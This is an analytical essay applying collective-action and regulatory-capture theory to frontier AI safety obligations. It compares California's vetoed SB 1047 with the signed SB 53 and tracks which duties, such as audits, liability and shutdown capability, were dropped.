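# The Political Economy of Frontier AI Safety Obligations

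## Concentrated costs, diffuse benefits and what the theory predicts

Frontier AI safety obligations are legal duties that governments place on the companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models, to prevent severe harm. Legislators are mostly concerned about models that help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, cyberattacks that run with little human involvement, and systems that their developers can no longer control. The European Union included such duties in its 2024 AI Act. California and New York enacted theirs in 2025, and Illinois approved a bill in 2026, while the US federal government has mostly opposed state laws on the subject.

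The few companies that develop frontier AI bear the cost of these duties, while any benefit goes to everybody as a somewhat lower chance of disaster. Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1960s that rules with this distribution of costs and benefits do badly in politics, even when they are worth far more than they cost. Whether the argument holds for frontier AI is less clear than it looks, because the companies are unusually few and rich, and they often disagree with one another.

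### What the duties are and who bears them

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of rules in *Toward a Federal Framework*, whose analysis runs to June 2026. They are six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, the commitments that companies signed around a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by the developer Anthropic. The same duties recur across these rules.

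- Safety framework: the developer writes a plan for identifying and reducing severe risks from its models, publishes it (usually with trade secrets removed) and keeps it up to date.
- Risk assessment: the developer evaluates what dangerous things a particular model could do.
- Mitigation: the developer takes measures to reduce the risks it has found, including security against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces.
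- Incident reporting: the developer tells the authorities about serious incidents before a deadline. Several of the American bills allow 15 days, or 24 hours when someone faces imminent death or serious injury.
- Third-party audit: a body independent of the developer checks its compliance or its safety practice.
- Whistleblower protection: employees can report dangers or violations to the government without retaliation from their employer.

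All nine texts require a framework, its publication, risk assessment and mitigation. Most protect whistleblowers, and most require incident reports. The texts differ on audits, and some legislatures have added audit requirements and later removed them.

These duties differ widely in cost. A developer that already has a safety framework spends little to comply with a law that requires it to publish one, and CSIS finds that the leading companies had adopted many of the common measures before any statute required them. An auditor with access to internal records costs more. If a law bans the release of models that pose too great a risk, a company could lose a whole product cycle. The number of duties in a law is therefore a poor guide to how demanding it is, and a law can become much less demanding while keeping most of them.

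Two kinds of threshold decide who has to comply. A compute threshold is set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Most of the American bills use 10^26, a figure from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and the EU applies its heaviest duties from 10^25. A revenue threshold is set by the company's annual revenue, $500 million in several American texts. Only a handful of firms can put together the chips, engineers and capital needed to train at the compute threshold, and the revenue threshold exempts any start-up or research group that reaches it with little income. CSIS, using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, counted three models above 10^26, from two developers, and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. That is probably an undercount, since leading developers seldom publish their training compute and outsiders have to estimate it.

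Legislators draw the line there to spare small firms and universities, which is sensible. But doing so also removes thousands of possible opponents, each with a small grievance, and leaves only a small group of opponents.

### Why five firms organise and 340 million people do not

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group will not necessarily try to get something just because all its members would gain from it. He was writing about collective goods, which benefit every member of a group once anyone provides them. A tariff, for example, protects every steelmaker, including those that paid nothing towards the lobbying. A member deciding whether to pay therefore weighs the full cost of contributing against only their own share of the benefit.

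Call the gain to the whole group *V*, one member's share of that gain *F*, and the cost of getting the good *C*. Olson's condition for a member to provide the good on his own is that *F* exceeds *C*/*V*, or in other words:

*F* × *V* > *C*

Olson's formula treats the good as something that money buys for certain. Lobbying can fail, and one person's contribution may change nothing, so politics needs a further term. Let *p* be the change in the probability of success that the member's effort brings about. He contributes if:

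*p* × *F* × *V* > *C*

Contributing is worthwhile for a member only if his share of the gain, multiplied by the amount his effort raises the odds of success, is worth more than what he gives up to make that effort. In a group of five equal members, his fraction of the gain, *F*, is one fifth, and a determined member can raise the probability of success, *p*, considerably. In a group of hundreds of millions, *F* and his effect on *p* are both so close to zero that no plausible total gain, *V*, would make contributing worthwhile.

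Olson sorted groups by whether they can overcome this collective action problem. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough to pay the whole cost alone, so someone probably will. In an "intermediate" group, no member would pay alone, but the group is small enough for members to notice who is shirking, and they may or may not reach a deal. In a "latent" group, nobody notices whether any one person contributes, so nobody has a reason to. Larger groups also cost more to organise, since someone has to find the members, bargain with them and staff an office. Large groups sometimes organise anyway, but in Olson's account they usually need compulsion or a benefit that only members receive. The American Medical Association, for example, attracted doctors by giving members its scientific journals, and their membership supported its lobbying.

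Olson's evidence came from American lobbying in the middle of the twentieth century. Leaving Indian tribes aside, 825 of the 1,247 organisations in a federal index of lobbies from the late 1940s represented business. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. These figures show which interests had organised but not whether they got their way, so they are better evidence for his claim about organising than for any claim about power. Olson thought single industries were strong on questions peculiar to themselves, such as tariffs and tax loopholes, but that business as a whole was not especially strong, because it is itself a latent group. The National Association of Manufacturers drew about half its money from 5 per cent of its members and still failed to stop measures it opposed.

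Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI safety rule would cost five developers $20 million each a year, or $100 million in total. It would give 340 million people benefits worth $1 billion a year, or about $2.94 each, for a net benefit of $900 million a year. Suppose also that a $5 million lobbying campaign would lower the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points if the developers ran it, or raise it by ten points if the public did. For simplicity, the example covers only one year of costs and benefits.

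| Who pays for the campaign | Stake in the rule | Expected gain from ten points | Worth $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | $20 million | $2 million | No |
| Five developers together | $100 million | $10 million | Yes |
| One resident | $2.94 | 29 cents | No |
| All residents together | $1 billion | $100 million | Yes |

The five developers are an intermediate group here. None of them would run the campaign alone, but if each puts in $1 million, each can expect to gain $2 million, and five firms can agree to that in a meeting. If the campaign moved the odds by more than 25 points, any one developer would pay for it alone and the group would be privileged. The residents would get a far better return from a joint campaign, twenty times its cost, for one and a half cents each, but nobody can collect that from 340 million people. A single resident's letter would move the odds by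 far less than the campaign's ten points. If it moved them by one in a million, it would be worth about three ten-thousandths of a cent to the resident, which is less than the price of the stamp.

So a legislator hears from the developers and almost nobody else, and a rule worth $900 million a year can fail to pass. Even if its benefits were ten times larger, each resident would have $29 at stake, and a ten-point increase in the rule's odds of passing would still be worth only $2.94 to that resident.

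Real safety rules are harder to win support for than the invented one, because nobody receives the $3. People instead get a slightly smaller chance of a very large loss. When a rule works, nothing visible happens, but developers see its cost in their accounts every year.

### From organised groups to regulation

Olson explained which groups organise, and the Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), asked what those groups then get from the state. He answered that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An essay in ProMarket (2021), the magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces Stigler's argument to Olson: producers are compact and well informed, consumers are neither, and politicians respond to whoever can help them.

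Stigler listed four things an industry might want from government: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. His favourite example was entry control. He noted that the board that regulated American airlines had not allowed one new trunk line since its creation in 1938. He argued that voters put up with this because a political decision binds everybody at once and polling the public on every airline route would be far too expensive, so they give their representatives wide discretion and stop watching.

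Stigler's thesis does not transfer neatly to frontier AI, because it is about rules that industries seek, and a safety obligation is usually a rule that somebody wants to impose on an industry. He admitted that such rules exist, giving the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards as examples, but he called them exceptional and said the same theory could explain them. His best example, state limits on the weight of trucks, shows how. Every American state had such limits by the early 1930s. He found them stricter where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks took most business from the railways, and looser where many farmers owned trucks and where roads were good. These three factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks, although road quality alone was not statistically significant for six-wheel trucks. Truckers faced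 an onerous rule because the railways, another organised industry, wanted it. To apply the theory to a safety obligation, one therefore has to ask whether any organised group wants the obligation imposed.

Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's, generalized the theory in 1976. In his model, a politician seeking votes trades off the support of producers against the support of consumers, so neither side normally gets everything it wants. Stigler's version, read strictly, predicts that a rule the industry opposes will not pass, while Peltzman's predicts a compromise in which the rule passes after losing whatever hurt the industry most.

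Peltzman has continued to qualify Stigler's original claim. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes his reading as less absolute than Stigler's, in that a rule may improve health or safety and still favour big firms. Proving a new drug safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can afford it more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but their fixed costs led many small banks to leave the business. In frontier AI, the revenue threshold partly addresses this problem by exempting small companies, though the firms above it still vary enormously in size. Another essay in ProMarket says more bluntly that Stigler "overclaims", and quotes his most famous sentence as proof. With the phrase "as a rule", Stigler generalises broadly from the few industries his paper examines.

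Some writers apply the theory to AI as a reason not to legislate. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites Stigler and Olson to argue that the large technology companies will shape the rules meant to constrain them, and that courts applying general law would do better. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, give a milder version, in which industry influence often works through expertise and agenda-setting and need not involve corruption. Most people now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the term does not appear in Stigler's article.

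The theory can explain both an industry that blocks a rule and one that welcomes it. If a weak law counts as a victory for the companies and a strict law as a trick by the biggest of them, no evidence could count against the theory. It can be tested only if someone specifies beforehand which companies a given rule would hurt.

### Wilson's four types

The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), thought Stigler had mistaken one kind of regulatory politics for all of it. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs fall on a few people or many, and whether their benefits go to a few or many, which gives four combinations.

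| | Benefits concentrated on a few | Benefits spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| Costs concentrated on a few | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as employers and unions do over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics: an organised industry faces an unorganised public, as over car safety or clean air |
| Costs spread over many | Client politics: an industry quietly obtains a favour, such as a limit on new competitors | Majoritarian politics: most people pay and most people gain, as with public pensions |

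Stigler's airlines are a case of client politics, but frontier AI safety obligations fall under entrepreneurial politics, where Olson's logic would predict no legislation at all. Yet the United States passed many laws of this kind in the 1960s and 1970s, including laws on car safety and air pollution that large manufacturers disliked. Wilson attributed them to people who acted on behalf of others who would not act for themselves. Ralph Nader did so for car buyers, helped by a scandal over how General Motors had treated him. A skilled advocate, or a crisis that frightens the public, can make up for the beneficiaries' lack of organisation.

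An advocate who can point to a scandal can get a bill through a legislature in a single session, which is a real exception to the pessimistic prediction. The exception is fragile because writing the detailed rules takes years and enforcement continues indefinitely. The companies will still have lawyers working on the rules after the advocate has moved on.

### Attention and time

Pepper Culpepper, another political scientist, studied the rules on corporate takeovers in several countries. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he argued that business has the most influence when salience, the attention voters pay to an issue, is low. When no voter follows a technical subject, politicians gain nothing by becoming experts in it and reporters gain nothing by writing about it. Officials rely on the people who do understand it, who mostly work for the companies, and decisions move to working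 groups where managers hold most of the knowledge. Once voters start to care, a politician can lose his seat for siding with the industry, and the companies' expertise and contacts give them much less influence.

Culpepper's claim fits with Olson's remark about single industries and national questions. A dispute over how many days a developer has to report an incident draws far less public attention than one over whether AI might kill people. The same law can draw attention while the legislature votes, lose it when an agency drafts the guidance, and regain it later. If Culpepper is right, developers should do better during the drafting than during the vote.

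In *Regulating AI* (2025), the economist Steven Callander adds timing to the theory. For an established technology, he argues, regulators can easily deal with industry power by setting the right rule before the industry grows strong. But nobody yet knows the right rule for AI. Regulators learn about a technology's harms mainly by watching people use it, and people use it more as the industry grows. That growth also gives the industry the political power to stop regulators from acting on what they have learned. A regulator therefore succeeds only if she learns enough to write a good rule while she can still pass it.

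Slowing the industry down does not obviously help the regulator, because it delays her learning as well as the growth of the industry's power. Callander's race resembles the older Collingridge dilemma, which Carvão and colleagues set out. In that dilemma, governments can change a technology early on but do not know its effects, and by the time they know the effects, change is difficult. The obstacle for Collingridge is the entrenched technology itself, while for Callander it is the lobby that has grown up around it.

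Callander names four factors that determine how much of an industry's market power becomes political power: how many votes the industry and its suppliers hold, how much the public sympathises with it, how much money it has, and where its voters live. Frontier developers have the money. They employ few people for their size and cluster in a few places, which should make them less politically powerful than one would expect from their valuations. But Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry as a warning, since by his account it became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

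He proposes two remedies. Legislators can give authority to an agency early, preferably a new one, and shield it from political pressure. Or they can shape the industry so that its money, jobs and popular appeal are not all concentrated in the same companies. He would prefer an industry whose firms compete in politics as well as in the market, because rivals will tell legislators things that a united industry would keep quiet. He also cites his earlier work with Li, in which market competition makes it harder to get firms to reveal what they know about harms, so he is relying on political rivalry to bring out that information. The argument is a short essay without equations or data, and it gives no way to tell how far along the race is.

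### What should happen, and what has to be true

Taken together, these theories say that frontier AI safety obligations should run into trouble at three points.

1. Adoption: legislators or governors will reject the obligations, or cut them down before they become law.
2. Implementation: after passage, amendments, guidance, codes of practice and postponed deadlines will soften them.
3. Enforcement: authorities will seldom investigate, and any penalties will be too small to change what a developer does.

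None of these is easy to observe. Measuring dilution requires a baseline, and the first draft of a bill is a doubtful one because sponsors sometimes include duties they expect to trade away. Some cuts also improve a law. A regulator may bring no cases because it is timid or because the companies are complying. Passage alone proves little either way. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while the ones that became law mirror what the industry already does, which is roughly what Peltzman would have predicted. A duty counts as evidence against the prediction if it costs the covered companies something, they fought it, and it survives in a form an authority enforces.

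The predictions also rest on three assumptions about the people involved. The first is that the beneficiaries are unorganised. That is true of the 340 million residents, but an advocacy group does not need them all as members if it has a few large donors. A donor who cares enough about AI risk to pay for a campaign himself is the single large member who makes a group privileged, even though his reasons may have nothing to do with his own $3. Olson conceded that his theory was "not particularly useful" for philanthropic groups, which are active here. CSIS notes that many of the same civil society organisations worked on both the EU code and the American state bills, some with money from the same philanthropies.

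Another assumption is that the cost is large enough to matter to the companies. In the invented example, each developer pays $20 million. For a firm just over the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 4 per cent of revenue, enough to make opposing the law worthwhile. For a firm with revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.1 per cent, and managers might pay it to avoid a bad headline. Developers probably fear other consequences of these laws more than compliance costs. A delayed release, liability after an accident or stricter laws later could each cost them far more than $20 million.

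The theory's prediction depends most on the assumption that the covered companies share an interest in stopping the rule. Olson observed that firms are rivals in the market, because a sale one makes is a sale another loses, and each would like the others to disappear. The same firms are normally allies in lobbying, because one firm's gain from lower taxes or a tariff leaves no less for the rest, and each welcomes all the help it can get. He wrote that whether firms behave as rivals or allies depends on what they are after, not on who they are. He included "any other change in government policy" among the goals that make firms allies.

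A safety obligation may not fit the pattern of concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. It can burden some developers more than others, and a firm may even support it for that reason. In the invented example, the balance changes if two of the five developers already do everything the rule demands, so that they pay nothing extra, and each would win $30 million of business from customers who want a compliant supplier. The other three still lose $20 million each. Each side then has $60 million at stake, and the two compliant developers have good reason to pay for the campaign that the public could not organise.

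Olson's account of small groups does not rule this out. Companies can act together easily when there are few of them, and they are likely to do so, but their small number does not determine which side they take. Five developers that agree form about the most effective lobby his theory allows, but if they disagree, they form two effective lobbies, one of which supports the rule.

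## California: the veto of SB 1047 and the passage of SB 53

California's legislature has passed two bills on frontier AI safety, both written by State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. SB 1047, passed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish how they handle such risks. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), called it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation. Because the author, the governor and most of the companies were the same both times, comparing the bills shows fairly well which duties Newsom would not accept.

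### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. A company that fine-tuned such a model (adjusted its weights with further training) would have become responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

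Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against sophisticated attackers, write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping training and every copy of the model it controlled. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training and testing.

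Under SB 1047, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year from 2026, and the developer would have had to publish the auditor's report with secrets removed. Companies that ran large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer renting enough capacity to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, keep payment records and be able to shut down the customer's machines. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations updating the compute thresholds.

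The bill would also have made developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, and the state's Attorney General could have sued over a breach. If the breach caused death, injury, damage to property or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 per cent for a repeat. Courts would have judged reasonable care partly by comparing a developer's protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models, so a stricter protocol at one company could have increased another's legal exposure.

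The blogger thezvi argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. This fairly describes much of the text, but it omits the parts that could have cost a developer a lot of money: the ban on releasing dangerous models and the duty of care.

### The fight over the bill

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored it. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. More than a hundred film and television figures signed a letter to Newsom in support. Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, called the decision tough but said California should probably pass the bill.

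Google, Meta and OpenAI objected to SB 1047. OpenAI told Wiener in August 2024 that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Meta warned that it would discourage developers from releasing models openly. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator campaigned against the bill alongside the trade associations, and the researchers Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun publicly opposed it. Eight of California's Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Newsom to veto it. CoinGeek reported that one of them, Zoe Lofgren, had already warned Wiener of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California.

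In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill in return for amendments, and Wiener accepted many of them in August. He acknowledged this publicly, and ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* quotes him as saying that the changes "do not reflect 100% of the changes requested by Anthropic". The amendments dropped the criminal perjury provisions and the proposed Frontier Model Division, and they limited the penalties that the Attorney General could seek before anyone was harmed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. No other large opponent changed sides.

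LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions of SB 1047 between 5 June and 22 August. The Assembly passed the last one by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed the next day by 30 to 9. Olson's logic does not predict such margins for a costly rule that a rich industry opposes. They are consistent with Wilson's, because the bill had a skilled advocate in Wiener and organised groups behind him. But the bill still needed the governor's signature, so its opponents had only to persuade him.

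### Why companies below the thresholds objected

According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, 165 companies and organisations registered opposition to SB 1047. Founders and investors were among the most vocal opponents. The bill's thresholds should have kept the opposition small, because a start-up that trained a model for $20 million, or adapted somebody else's for $1 million, had no obligations under the bill.

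Many start-ups depended on open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter them. The duties in SB 1047 extended to "derivatives" of a covered model, including unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, so a developer had to consider before release what others might do to its model. But the shutdown duty applied only to copies that the developer controlled, and anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model took on the duties for the result. Supporters added that negligence law already exposes companies to lawsuits over foreseeable harm. Even so, a company that earns nothing directly from publishing its weights has little reason to accept a new legal risk for doing so. If Meta had stopped publishing them, start-ups would have lost a free input even though the law did not apply to them.

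Opponents also feared the precedent SB 1047 would set. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds by regulation, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million cost floor. The agency would therefore have had less power to extend the law to small companies than opponents tended to suggest. The more realistic danger was that other states could copy the law with lower thresholds. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom later offered SB 53 as a blueprint for other states.

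Hundreds of small firms with small grievances should have had the same collective action problem as the public, but investors probably solved it for them. A venture capital firm holds shares in many start-ups, so it bears part of each one's loss and can afford to pay for a campaign by itself. Olson calls a group with such a large member "privileged". Start-ups and academics also attract more public sympathy than Google does, and sympathy is one of Callander's four factors. Big tech had asked for the veto too. But afterwards Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, thanked Newsom for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

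### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's size threshold. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, more specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous or worse. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted a law based on empirical analysis of what AI systems could do. He did not say that the bill was too expensive, and he accepted that the state had a role. He also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe.

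Newsom then asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to supply that analysis. It was led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Li had argued against SB 1047 in *Fortune* that August, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up, World Labs.

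### The working group's report and the new bill

The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. The report endorsed no particular bill. It described the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as unclear but growing, and recommended a policy of "trust but verify". Legislative staff later quoted its support for published risk assessments by developers, independent evaluation, whistleblower protection, and serious-incident reporting that is mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. Citing the tobacco industry's concealment of its own cancer research, the group argued that the state should make developers share what they know about their models' risks, because they know the most. It also advised legislators to keep any threshold open to revision and cautioned against generic thresholds based on a developer's size, since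 small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models.

Wiener already had a bill to put this into, SB 53, which he had introduced in January 2025 with whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0 in May, so the vote is not evidence of senators' views on frontier safety duties. Wiener added those in July, in the form of safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting. He ended one social media message announcing the changes with "No liability", which MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* identifies as the important difference from the previous year's bill.

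The Assembly's privacy committee made the bill stricter on 16 July. Its hearing analysis, *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), sets out amendments requiring developers to undergo annual third-party audits. The auditors would have checked only whether a developer followed its own protocol, and the requirement would have begun in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The committee also required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but did not require them to have that ability. It approved the bill with no votes against, and Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that it did so despite renewed objections from the technology industry.

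The audit duty lasted seven weeks. On 5 September, with about a week of the session left, amendments on the Assembly floor removed it together with much else. The committee held another hearing on 11 September because the text had changed so much. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, limits testimony to two witnesses a side, with two minutes each. Her staff's new analysis, also published as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes and explains them as a response to "opposition concerns". Besides dropping audits, legislators had:

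- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- taken contractors out of the whistleblower protections;
- replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's scope with annual advice from the state's Department of Technology;
- let developers send their risk assessments of internally used models to the state in confidence, where the July text had required publication.

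One change tightened the bill by defining a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, down from 100. Bauer-Kahan had challenged the higher figure in an earlier hearing.

No legislator has taken responsibility for the individual cuts. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that they came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He also said that Anthropic had given technical assistance and that Wiener had talked with the trade group TechNet. When the Public Press asked who had edited particular lines and why, Wiener's office replied that it was "unable to answer these questions". The sequence fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics, because the committee added audits at a public hearing over the industry's objections and they were later removed in private talks.

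The Assembly passed the final text of SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### The two texts compared

The right-hand columns follow the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (signed, 2025) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers above 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Changed |
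| Safety framework | Write, follow and publish a detailed protocol | Write, follow and publish a framework | Survived, with less detail |
| State access to redacted parts | Attorney General may see the full text | No such right | Dropped |
| Dangerous models | No release or use if an unreasonable risk remains | No ban | Dropped |
| Liability for harm | Duty of reasonable care, with penalties tied to training cost | No duty of care; up to $1 million for breaking the disclosure rules or one's own framework | Dropped |
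| Shutdown capability | Required before training | Not required | Dropped |
| Third-party audit | Every year from 2026 | None; developers describe how they use outside evaluators | Dropped |
| Computing clusters | Operators must check and record customers | No duty | Dropped |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | Weakened |
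| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees responsible for managing critical safety risks | Narrowed |
| Oversight body | Board of Frontier Models approves changes of threshold | Department of Technology advises the legislature | Weakened |
| Report on each new model | No public report; signed compliance statement to the Attorney General | Public transparency report at release | New |
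| Risks from internal use | Same test as for release | Regular confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | New form |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned | Survived |

The two bills' incident-reporting rules differ in more than the deadline. SB 1047 counted the theft of a model's weights as an incident by itself, as did the July draft of SB 53. The signed law requires a developer to report a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of stolen weights can train the safeguards away. An injury might come months after the theft, when a report would be too late to serve as a warning.

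The law requires a large developer to follow its own framework, but without the audits, no independent person has to check whether it does. The state therefore depends on employees to speak up, and the outside testers who examine models for dangerous behaviour no longer have the whistleblower protection that the July draft gave them.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. It lets the Attorney General fine a developer for a missing document even when nobody has been harmed or is about to be, which SB 1047 would not have allowed.

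### Where the developers stood in 2025

The San Francisco Public Press counted five companies covered by SB 53: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The companies did not lobby as a group.

Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. In its letter, which the Assembly committee's analysis reproduces, the company preferred federal rules but said that AI would not wait for "consensus in Washington". It praised SB 53 for using disclosure in place of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and wrote that the requirements would formalise what Anthropic and many other developers already did. It also argued that without a law, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and that a common legal standard would keep competition fair. This argument may be correct, even though a company that already pays for such programmes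 has an obvious interest in seeing its rivals pay too.

OpenAI wrote to Newsom with objections but did not ask him to reject regulation outright. It wanted the state to treat any company that complied with federal or international frameworks as complying with California's law. The signed law allows this only for incident reporting, where the Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal rule as a substitute if it is at least roughly as strict. International frameworks do not count. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* judged OpenAI's complaints about stifled innovation even weaker once the audit requirement had been dropped. After the signing, OpenAI welcomed the route to harmonisation with federal rules.

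Google took no public position on SB 53. Meta had launched a super PAC to resist state regulation, but called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. xAI did not join Anthropic in supporting the bill, although its founder, Elon Musk, had backed the stricter SB 1047 a year earlier.

Trade associations spoke for some companies that were silent on SB 53 themselves. Google and Meta both belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which joined TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce in a letter opposing the bill unless the legislature amended it further. The associations acknowledged "meaningful improvements" but asked for a 60-day period to correct violations, lighter penalties, protection for trade secrets and no special whistleblower rules. They also complained that the bill exempted small developers, and quoted the working group's remarks about DeepSeek. The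 working group's evidence gave this complaint some support. Companies above the threshold would also have gained if their smaller competitors had to comply, and a bill that covered those competitors would have led start-ups to oppose it again.

Most of those start-ups did not join the opposition to SB 53. The committee's analysis for 11 September lists five organisations against the bill and four that would oppose it unless amended, nearly all of them trade associations. The two tallies may not use the same method, but the drop from 165 to nine is too large for that to explain. SB 53 did not make developers liable for what others did with their models, so investors and users of open-weight models had much less to fear. The bill's supporters, including labour unions, children's advocates and AI safety groups, remained organised.

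### Dilution or evidence

One can read this history as an industry cutting a law down until it required nothing new, or as a legislature replacing an overconfident bill with one that matched what people knew. Both readings are partly right, and the change from SB 1047 to the July draft of SB 53 is consistent with either. The working group had recommended transparency and independent evaluation, and Wiener wrote a bill about transparency. But the same governor had just vetoed SB 1047, so Wiener also had reason to write a bill the governor would sign. If he dropped liability because he expected a veto, the industry won that concession without having to ask for it in 2025.

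Newsom's message fits the evidence reading better than his conduct does. His main complaint about SB 1047 was that it singled out large models and ignored how people used them. SB 53 keeps the same compute threshold, adds a revenue threshold, and also disregards how people use a model. If the false sense of security had been the decisive problem, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. His complaint about strict standards applies much less to SB 53, which sets hardly any. SB 53 also cost the companies much less, and that change plausibly mattered most to him, though he could reasonably have thought a less expensive law was the better response to uncertain risks.

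The September amendments are more informative because the report was by then three months old and the evidence had hardly changed. Cuts guided by the report should have brought the bill closer to it. A few did, such as keeping assessments of internal models confidential, which fits the working group's warning against publishing details of specific vulnerabilities. Others moved the bill further from the report. Legislators removed the audit duty, which the committee's staff noted had matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation. They raised the revenue threshold fivefold, although the group had advised against relying on a developer's size. They also narrowed the incidents that developers must report, although the group had wanted reporting that would enlarge the evidence base. Dilution is the better explanation for these changes, and the staff attributed the package to opposition,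 not to the report.

SB 53 requires more than the companies already did, although its supporters came close to saying otherwise. The sponsors called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing" in a letter reproduced in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener described the bill as codifying voluntary commitments. Supporters had good reason to say this, since it could help win votes. But while a company can abandon a voluntary commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient, SB 53 requires it to publish any material change to its framework with a justification, and penalizes it for breaking the framework before changing it. SB 53 also requires confidential summaries on internal models and incident reports to the state, which go beyond publishing a safety plan. These added burdens are modest, and far lighter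 than a ban on release.

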